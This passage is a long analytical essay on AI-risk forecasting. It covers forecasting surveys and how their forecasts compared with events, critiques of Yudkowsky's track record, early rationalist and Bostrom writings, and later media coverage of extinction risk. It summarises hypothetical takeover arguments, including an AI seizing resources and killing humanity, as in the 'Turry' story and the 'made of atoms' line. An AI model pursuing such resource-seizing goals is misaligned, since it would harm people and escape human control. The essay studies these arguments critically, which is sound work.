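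The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May, nine months after the previous one, in which panellists again rated how much AI would matter by 2040. The ten-point scale puts electricity, a "technology of the century", at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, although no one had organised a debate between them.

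On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for an AI that can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. Human-level here meant beating nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If that happens, the superforecasters expect it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI able to replace all human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. That was a harder test because it included physical work, but the difference is so large that many of them must have changed their minds.

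The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it applies only if the event ever happens. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, and multiplying it by the 50% chance of a date no later than 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so their overall probability reaches 50% somewhere in the 2050s.

Even the new forecasts were soon too low. In the same survey, the median expert expected METR's time horizon for 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed.

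In October 2026, Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compared the forecasts of several groups with eighteen months of events. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, though modestly. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. The table gives some of the forecasts he used, including two of his own that were higher than most.

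| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

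Todd thinks he made two errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow halfway back to its old pace. He also expected scores to rise by a constant number of percentage points. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress will take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

This is good evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, but weaker evidence about whom to trust. When progress speeds up, whoever predicted the most progress will look best, and company leaders would have an incentive to predict fast progress even if it were slow. The period also contains a single long surprise, much like the four AI questions in the tournament. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

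The underestimates aren't universal either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a different survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their one bad miss was on a computer hacking test, where they underestimated the score by 20 percentage points. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other signs of progress, such as computing power and the number of papers. So the recent underestimates mainly concern what AI systems can do, and people who follow the field closely seem able to avoid some of them.

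### The audit of Yudkowsky

Tournaments test groups, but many people who worry about AI got their worry from Yudkowsky. In April 2022 he published an essay arguing that humanity was almost certain to lose and could only hope to "die with dignity". The essay alarmed many readers, though it contained little new argument. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, in which he asked whether Yudkowsky's past forecasts justify giving his numbers special weight. Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent.

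His clearest examples are old predictions that did not come true. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and to wipe out humanity by default. That was part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute, since he thought only a superintelligence built in time could prevent the disaster. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also announced a new programming language, Flare, which was supposed to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

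Garfinkel's later examples are more open to dispute. He thought that in the 2008 debate Yudkowsky was far more confident in a sudden takeoff than his arguments justified, and that events over the next decade were evidence against the view. He made a similar complaint about the early 2010s, when Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% based on arguments that mostly assumed such a takeoff. He conceded that Hanson had also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

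Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had used the cases that first came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He had estimated in the post that there was about a 50% chance he would eventually want to correct something. He later did, admitting that he had never really defended his main claim about how far to defer. Hand-picked examples can show that someone is capable of serious overconfidence, but not how often it happens.

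Some readers thought the oldest examples were unfair, because Yudkowsky was about twenty in 1999 and has since disowned what he wrote before 2003. One commenter compared citing them to digging up somebody's school essays. Garfinkel replied that few students start an organisation to prevent the catastrophe they wrote about. He also thought the old prediction was too similar to the current one to ignore, because both times Yudkowsky predicted near-certain death from a technology that didn't yet exist.

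Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Yudkowsky had worked out the case for taking AI risk seriously years before almost anyone else, and for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Cautious researchers have cleaner records partly because they have made fewer claims. Ngo proposed discounting Yudkowsky's confidence but still giving his general view of the subject a lot of weight.

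Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that the numbers matter whenever somebody has to choose, as when a charity decides between preventing extinction from AI and preventing it from a pandemic. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, the pandemic work helps in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the chance is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value. Ngo disagreed, because he thought a donor who adopts Yudkowsky's probability of doom should also adopt his view that money can do little about it.

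Ngo is persuasive about whose ideas deserve study, but Garfinkel claimed only that readers shouldn't adopt Yudkowsky's probability just because it is his. Yudkowsky's originality gives them little reason to adopt it, and may even be a reason for caution, since someone can reach a conclusion before everyone else by needing less evidence for it.

### AI forecasters

By 2026 AI systems were forecasting about as well as the people in these tournaments. Zhang, Tetlock and their colleagues built ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so that no model can have read the answers. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objected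 that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professionals on Metaculus still beat the best bots that spring. But de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that by late August bots held five of the top ten places in the site's summer contest. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concluded that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, though it remains less reliable on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the economy. Top human and AI forecasters also both underestimated AI in the summer of 2026, when they gave it a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution in September.

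## What rationalists told the public before 2017

Most of the scored forecasts are recent. Before 2017, outsiders learned about the community's ideas from essays, book chapters and conference talks, and later from a best-selling book and some very popular blog posts. These sources show what rationalists claimed and how sure they said they were, but contain surprisingly few probabilities.

### From hurrying the singularity to warning about it

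At 17, Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. In November 1996 he announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the Extropians' mailing list. The "singularity" is the point at which minds much cleverer than today's humans take over technological progress, so nobody before it can predict what comes after. The announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The essay opened with the same arithmetic as Solomonoff's model, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last.

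Yudkowsky got the idea from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library, reading a sentence about a point where "extrapolation breaks down", and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the technology and resources needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. He founded the Singularity Institute the following year.

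The warnings began soon afterwards. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical paper from 2001, Yudkowsky asked whether such a mind would help or harm the world, and how to design one that would help. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) said he had changed his mind by correcting a bias. He had been judging technologies by how good they sounded, so AI, from which he expected the most, had worried him least. When he worked through the details, he decided that the most powerful technologies also carried the most difficult risks. No event in AI research prompted this. He changed his mind by thinking, which is to his credit, but neither his early optimism nor his later fear had been tested.

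Bostrom wrote for academic journals and was more careful with dates. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he made a case for superhuman AI by about 2033. Like Moravec, he started by estimating the brain's computing power. He assumed about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 connections carrying about 100 signals a second, and 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Moravec's method, based on the retina, gave 10^14. The fastest computer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and speeds were doubling every 12 to 18 months. At that pace, computers would reach Moravec's estimate between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

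The hardware kept to this schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the low estimate by 2005, and the fastest machines passed the high one by 2020. Progress on the software was slower. Bostrom had thought that scientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by 2012, though he called this "a wild guess".

In 2008 Bostrom added a postscript to the paper. He wrote that he had outlined the case for superintelligence by 2033, that somebody could equally outline a case against it, and that he personally gave it a probability of less than 50%. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that logs old predictions, lists the paper as a forecast with a "predicted arrival" of 2033, and its summary of the argument leaves out the postscript. Yet the site quotes Bostrom's sentence with the words "[i.e. this] century" inserted, and this is the exact version he quoted in the postscript when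 he explained that he had not meant it as a forecast.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the subject its name. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. It is a mistake to quote this figure as the chance of extinction from AI, because it covers every cause, and Bostrom gave no separate figure for AI. It also includes futures in which people survive but never develop into something much greater. And it has no deadline, so events could prove it right but never wrong.

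In 2002 Nick Bostrom, one of the main authors on AI risk, ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, though only as a basis for discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He thought a war against human-like robots was extremely unlikely. He also argued that it would be good to get superintelligence early, because it could help people survive the other dangers, especially nanotechnology.

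### The two chapters of 2008

Yudkowsky's most respectable early publications were two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. In *Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky had asked readers of SL4, the Extropians' list and several other mailing lists for corrections to the drafts.

One chapter reviews experiments on human error, many of which suggest that people take extinction too lightly. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a human extinction. They also respond weakly to scale. When researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People also look to others when deciding how to react. When smoke seeped into a room during one experiment,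 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

Other experiments in the chapter give readers reason to doubt predictions of doom. At a forecasting congress, one group of professionals estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher estimate for a break in relations together with a Russian invasion of Poland, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The same mistake can make a vivid account of an AI takeover seem more likely than it is. Yudkowsky accepted this, but replied that extinction could happen in many ways and that people underestimate the chance of at least one of several unlikely events. With seven independent dangers of 10% each, for example, that chance is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%.

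The chapter's most candid passage is about overconfidence. It describes a study in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and the answer fell outside 43% of the time. Yudkowsky then recalled that he had once claimed a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. He now called this "complete gibberish" but did not offer a better estimate. A reader in 2008 would have learned a good deal from the two chapters about how to judge a forecast, but neither gives a probability that AI will cause a disaster.

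Yudkowsky also warned readers against using the research only on their opponents, since that would make them slower to change their own minds. He did not always follow this advice. Nearly all the possible reasons he listed for why so few people work on existential risk are errors that make the danger look smaller than it is. He also wrote that when experts put the odds against something at "a million to one" without solid data, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1. By the same rule, a claim that doom is nearly certain deserves a similar discount, which is close to what Garfinkel later argued about Yudkowsky.

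A reader could enjoy all of this without thinking about AI. In the CBS News column *Heuristics and Biases*, a friend of Yudkowsky's recommended the chapter as the best introduction to the psychology of error they had read.

The other chapter argues that AI is dangerous by default. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of that chapter, admits that there are no accident statistics for AI and no precise model of it, and argues that this makes an AI catastrophe more worrying. This is only half right, because a lack of data is as good a reason to reject confident alarm as it is to reject confident reassurance.

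He began with people's habit of imagining other minds as human. Old science fiction magazines showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, as if an insect would find them attractive. He argued that human minds are very similar because they share an evolutionary history, but an AI need not share any of it, and two AI designs might differ more than a person and a petunia. An AI would therefore care about people only if somebody had built it to.

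Next he argued that people underestimate what intelligence can do, because the word makes them think of the gap between Einstein and a village idiot rather than the gap between humans and mice. He wrote that an AI far above the human level could invent its own tools, such as molecular machines that rearrange matter, and that everything would then happen at the AI's pace. It could harm people without hating them because, in the chapter's most famous line, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

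The argument is weakest where it moves from the huge variety of possible minds to the danger of the minds people will build. Engineers choose designs rather than picking a mind at random, and they can train a system on human writing and reward the behaviour they like. Yudkowsky answered that wanting a friendly AI is different from knowing how to make one. His example was a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and then make that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent version might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

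In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general way of describing systems that pursue rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard seems right about the terminology, but Yudkowsky's worry doesn't depend on the terminology. Any learning system can do well in training by learning something slightly different from what its designers intended. The chapter's imagined example can't show how often that would happen or how bad the results would be.

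Some of the chapter has aged well. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would pile up methods that worked, without deeply understanding the result, and would still expect it to be friendly. This fairly describes how companies now build AI, except that they also test for bad behaviour. But he also said that hoping for intelligence from a neural network trained by backpropagation (a method of adjusting its connections to reduce its errors) was like alchemy, and the leading systems of 2026 are networks of this kind.

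### Karnofsky's objections and his change of mind

The most thorough early criticism came from Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 he posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong, explaining why he would not recommend donating to the institute.

Karnofsky doubted that the institute's work would make anyone safer. The institute hoped to give a very powerful AI the right goal, but he thought an AI built to pursue any goal to the utmost would be extremely dangerous, because a small mistake in the goal could be fatal. He preferred "tool AI", and his example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. He saw no reason why more advanced AI couldn't work the same way. He also thought the institute's scenario depended on many specific things happening together. In his chapter on biases,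 Yudkowsky had told readers to look for this weakness. Karnofsky also saw few impressive achievements or endorsements to support the institute's high opinion of its own rationality.

LessWrong's users made this attack on their founder's organisation one of the site's highest-rated posts. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted much of the criticism of how it was run and listed what he was doing about it. Yudkowsky responded to the argument about tool AI by saying that Google Maps only has to compare routes by a simple measure such as travel time, while a tool asked for a cure for cancer would have to search an enormous number of plans and judge their effects on the world. He argued that its designers would still have to specify which effects matter, and that human approval wouldn't make the winning plan safe if it was too complicated for people to check. He also denied that his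 institute had missed an obvious idea, since the leading AI textbook didn't discuss tool AI either.

Each was partly right. The first chatbots were much closer to Karnofsky's tools than to anything in the 2008 chapter, but companies soon began turning them into agents because customers preferred having a job done to reading instructions for it.

In 2016 Karnofsky announced that he had changed his mind about AI risk and would make it a priority for Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, a forecast that nobody can score before 2036. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, as the institute was now called, $500,000 that year, but stated strong reservations about its research.

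This is some of the best evidence that the rationalists' arguments could persuade a sceptic, because he had published his objections four years earlier. It is only one case, though, and he was not detached. In the post explaining his change of mind, he also described how much his opinion of the effective altruism community had risen.

### Conferences and a boy wizard

The institute held its own public events, the Singularity Summits, every year from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky started them with the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was far better known and far more optimistic about the future. The New Atlantis (2009) covered that year's meeting in New York, where Yudkowsky presented his chapter on biases. The reporter followed the argument but found him "unnecessarily condescending".

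Sharing a stage with Kurzweil brought rationalists an audience but also confused people. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist recalls a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky that went badly because the journalist had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

The Summits also helped advance AI. Around the 2010 meeting, two founders of the AI company DeepMind met Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it became one of the leading AI laboratories.

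Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* probably reached more people than the Summits did, but it contains almost nothing about AI. Its hero teaches his friends the psychology from the 2008 chapter. In one scene he gives Hermione a famous puzzle in which she must guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Most people test only examples that fit their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and never discover that any three rising numbers satisfy the rule. The story drew readers to a way of thinking and to a website, and those who stayed read about AI later.

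### *Superintelligence* and the year that followed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) expressed surprise that such a dense book had become a best-seller. Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* and found it clearer and more rigorous than any earlier work on the subject. Until then, he wrote, the subject had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists.

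The book cites Yudkowsky's chapter and makes a similar argument. Bostrom argues that intelligence does not determine goals, so a very clever AI could want almost anything, and that nearly any goal would give it a reason to protect itself and gather resources. An answer in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) used the philosopher David Hume to explain the first idea to general readers. Two minds could agree on every fact about the universe and still disagree about whether a galaxy of happy civilisations is better than one full of paperclips.

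Bostrom writes very differently from Yudkowsky. He warns in the preface to *Superintelligence* that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". He reports his survey with Müller but says its respondents gave too little probability to human-level AI arriving much later. He gives no probability of his own that AI will destroy humanity.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Loukides (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, replied that there were reasons for concern, but different ones from Musk's. Musk's remark about the demon reached far more people than Bostrom's arguments and qualifications did. The book can't have started Musk's worry, because in June, before it came out, he had told CNBC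 that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on them, and had brought up *The Terminator*. In his chapter on biases, Yudkowsky complains about people using the film this way, as if it were a historical example.

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a private conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and then published an open letter. One of its founders, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, had become interested in the subject by reading Yudkowsky and had donated to the Singularity Institute. The signatories included Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers. The very mildly worded letter says that AI could bring great benefits and asks for research on how to obtain them while "avoiding potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention extinction, though an attached research agenda discusses loss of control alongside unemployment, law and weapons.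 But CNET reported that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines".

Because the letter was so mild, many researchers could sign it, and their signatures are weak evidence of what they believed. Someone who put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and someone who put it at 50% could both agree that research on pitfalls was worthwhile. The letter still had practical effects. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it began to fund 37 research projects, with some help from Open Philanthropy.

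In the same month, Tim Urban published two long, illustrated posts about superintelligence on his blog Wait But Why. They probably introduced more people to Bostrom's argument than his book *Superintelligence* did. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* suggested the posts to readers who wanted something shorter than the book, but noted that GiveWell didn't necessarily agree with everything in them.

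Many AI researchers found the sudden attention odd. One told MIT Technology Review that having to explain that AI wasn't about to take over the world was "certainly a new concern", since the machines were still so stupid that "artificial stupidity" might have been a better name for the field. Journalists often quoted such people to show that only outsiders were afraid. Alexander responded in May 2015 with "AI Researchers on AI Risk", a collection of statements by researchers who took the danger seriously. He argued that the skeptics and the worried researchers hardly differed in practice, since both thought that a few bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research.

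Alexander's hand-picked list could refute the claim that no expert was worried, which was his aim, but it couldn't show how many were. Grace's first survey measured that a year later. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which suggests that Alexander had found more than a few eccentrics, but that most of the field was much calmer than the people he quoted.

### One argument in three texts

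Yudkowsky's line about atoms makes it possible to follow a single argument from his 2008 chapter to *Superintelligence* and then to Wait But Why.

In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI had molecular nanotechnology, or something equally fast, and its goals took no account of what happens to living things, the result would be fatal. He didn't say how likely these conditions were.

Bostrom kept the argument about atoms and made its conditions more explicit. He argued that the first superintelligence may be powerful enough to shape the whole future, may have final goals nothing like ours, and would probably have reasons to gather resources. Human bodies are resources because they consist of "conveniently located atoms", and he concluded that the outcome "could easily" be rapid extinction. He admitted to loose ends in this reasoning and spent much of the rest of the book on ways to prevent such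 an outcome.

Urban turned the argument into a story. A small company builds Turry, an AI that practises writing a friendly note by hand. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone, and starts covering the galaxy with notes. Urban explains that Turry doesn't hate people, who are simply "a convenient source of atoms". The story keeps almost all of the argument's mechanism, including the nanotechnology. But it loses the qualifier "could easily", because in a story the AI either kills everyone or doesn't.

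Urban conveyed some of the uncertainty elsewhere in the post by reporting the average answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey, which gave a 52% chance of a good or extremely good outcome and a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad one. A careful reader of Wait But Why therefore saw more numbers than a reader of the 2008 chapter. But Urban did not mention Bostrom's doubts about the survey's dates, and he labelled the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI "optimistic", "realistic" and "pessimistic". These labels make a statement of uncertainty read more like three rival predictions.

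Yudkowsky later broke the argument into separate points for Caplan (2016). One was that people are made of atoms an AI could use for paperclips, so leaving them alive has an "opportunity cost". Another was that AIs could gain ability rapidly and that large differences in ability could result. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but disputed the point about rapid gains, and he found some of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

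### Who else was worried

Several people with no connection to the rationalists reached the same conclusion, some of them much earlier, so the public might have heard about AI risk without the rationalists.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the central problem in *Science* in 1960, before Yudkowsky was born. If people use a machine that they can't interrupt, he wrote, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared the danger to the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice. Hibbard's smiley-face problem is an example of the same danger. Good's paper on the intelligence explosion followed in 1965. Burden et al. (2023) find similar fears in *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler and Isaac Asimov, though they consider most thinking on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative.

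Vinge addressed a wider audience in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He also asked whether anyone could steer events so that people survived. Vinge was the source of Yudkowsky's interest, so here he influenced the future rationalists rather than the other way round. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues acknowledged this influence in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the institute's case that begins with Good and cites Vinge and Kurzweil.

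In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans extinct, and proposed giving up the most dangerous research. He quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%. Rationalists were therefore not the first to put a probability on catastrophe. Bostrom notes that President Kennedy is said to have once put the chance of nuclear war "somewhere between one out of three and even".

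Joy reached his view before the rationalist community existed, but his sources were Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, whom the Extropians also read. Bostrom had started from much the same books, and in his paper on existential risks two years later he thanked Joy for discussions.

The hardest case is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI. The first edition came out in 1995, when Yudkowsky was a teenager with no publications, and it ended with the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. The third edition, in 2009, discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Russell had therefore raised the question before he read the rationalists' answer, and we can't tell from the citation how much that answer changed his mind.

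Hawking's case is similar. In May 2014 he wrote with Russell and two fellow physicists in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The article appeared two months before *Superintelligence*, so the book can't have prompted it. But the article complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks outside four non-profit institutes, including MIRI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Future of Life Institute, which one of the physicists, Max Tegmark, had just helped to found. By December, when Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", he had already signed an article that recommended the rationalists and their allies.

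Sceptics also traced the fear of AI to origins outside the rationalist community. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, traces it to I. J. Good and calls true AI "utterly implausible".

The case for influence is strongest for Tallinn and Karnofsky, who acted and gave their reasons. Musk's recommendation shows that the book reached him, but he was already worried. For Russell and Hawking, the record shows contact but not whether they would have spoken out without it. Distinctive wording, such as the phrase about conveniently located atoms, is good evidence of where an argument came from because two people are unlikely to come up with it independently, but it is little evidence of why anyone believed the argument.

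Acknowledgements are even weaker evidence of agreement. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky thanked Hanson, who publicly disputed its central claim two years later, and Hibbard, who had just written a rebuttal. Acknowledgements do show who read whose work before publication. Bostrom thanked Hanson and Peter McCluskey in his 1998 paper, Yudkowsky thanked Bostrom, Hanson and McCluskey in 2006, and McCluskey was still arguing about AI in the 2022 tournament. When members of such a small circle agree, their agreement should count for little more than one opinion. Wiener's warning is better evidence that the problem is real, because he wrote from outside the circle and 36 years before Yudkowsky's first essay, though he gave no date or probability.

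## AI risk in the mass media since 2017 and its effect on audiences

Since 2017 the rationalists' argument has reached people who never read LessWrong or Bostrom, through a news site, *TIME*, a White House press briefing and, in September 2026, a resignation post with more than 100 million views. These versions omitted most of the argument's conditions and often added a percentage.

### From an explainer to a cry of despair

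In December 2018 the news site Vox published *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (Piper, 2018), a long guide for readers new to AI risk. It opened with the warnings from Hawking and Musk and then worked through nine questions. It also covered "recursive self-improvement", Good's old idea of machines that design better machines. Piper had written a blog popular with rationalists before joining Vox.

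Piper qualified the guide's claims, writing that many researchers believe advanced AI could end all life on Earth "if deployed carelessly" and acknowledging that nobody can easily predict how more sophisticated systems will behave. Piper also relied on people with a reputation outside the rationalist community, including Russell and a colleague. CHAI (2018), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced that Piper had quoted them under the headline "CHAI Influences Vox Article".

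Yudkowsky wrote his April 2022 post "Death With Dignity" for insiders and used their mathematics. He measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so anyone who doubles the odds earns one "bit". One bit raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, or a 0.1% chance to about 0.2%. Both gains count equally, which gives people who think the cause is nearly lost a reason to keep working. His own view was bleaker, and he wrote that a doubling would take the chances "from 0% to 0%".

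Yudkowsky's post presenting dying with dignity as MIRI's new strategy appeared on April Fools' Day. The title was a joke, but his pessimism was serious. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish objected to the attitude even assuming Yudkowsky was right about the odds. Ladish found the slogan depressing and preferred a card player's advice to work out which cards could still win the game and play for those.

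### *TIME* and the White House

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought it asked for too little, and TIME published his reasons on 29 March. Much of the argument, including the line about atoms, came from his 2008 chapter.

The article does not give a probability or a date. Near the beginning, Yudkowsky writes that the "most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI, in anything like present circumstances, is that everyone dies. Taken literally, that could mean a risk of 60%, but by the end he presents the outcome as certain: "If we go ahead on this everyone will die".

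The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the article with President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy said an expert had warned that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". The reporters laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who said the administration had a "comprehensive process" in place. Doocy left out "most likely" and the condition that somebody must first build a superhuman AI. The headline of Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023) shortened the warning further, to whether AI development "means" everyone will die.

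Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. Two days later he clarified that he meant conventional strikes, even if the country that owned the data centre threatened nuclear retaliation. He said he didn't expect any government to adopt the plan. The case for such a plan depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Someone who is nearly certain of extinction might reasonably risk a war to prevent it, but someone who puts the risk at 1% would need a much stronger argument.

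### A sentence that many people could sign

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It called on the world to treat preventing extinction from AI as "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence so that more people could agree with it. Hundreds signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

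Unlike the open letter of 2015, this one named extinction, so a signature is stronger evidence that the signatory worried about it, though it doesn't show how likely they thought it was. Some critics suspected that the companies wanted publicity, or rules that would hamper their competitors. Still, officials reacted differently this time. Two months after the laughter, Jean-Pierre told reporters that the country had to reduce AI's risks to benefit from it, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the issue "very carefully".

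### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI had spent most of its existence on technical research. In a strategy update published in early 2024, it recalled its earlier verdict that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and announced that its new top priority was public communication and changing policy (MIRI, 2024). It had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI. The main product of this shift was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. MIRI (2025) described the book and its publicity as unlike anything it had tried before.

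*Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?*, on the book's website, says that modern AIs are "more grown than crafted", behave in ways nobody asked for, and are on course to become more capable than any human. It adds that "nearly half the field" shares the authors' concern. This resembles the AI Impacts result, in which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. However, a researcher who gives a 10% chance disagrees with the book's title, which says that everyone dies.

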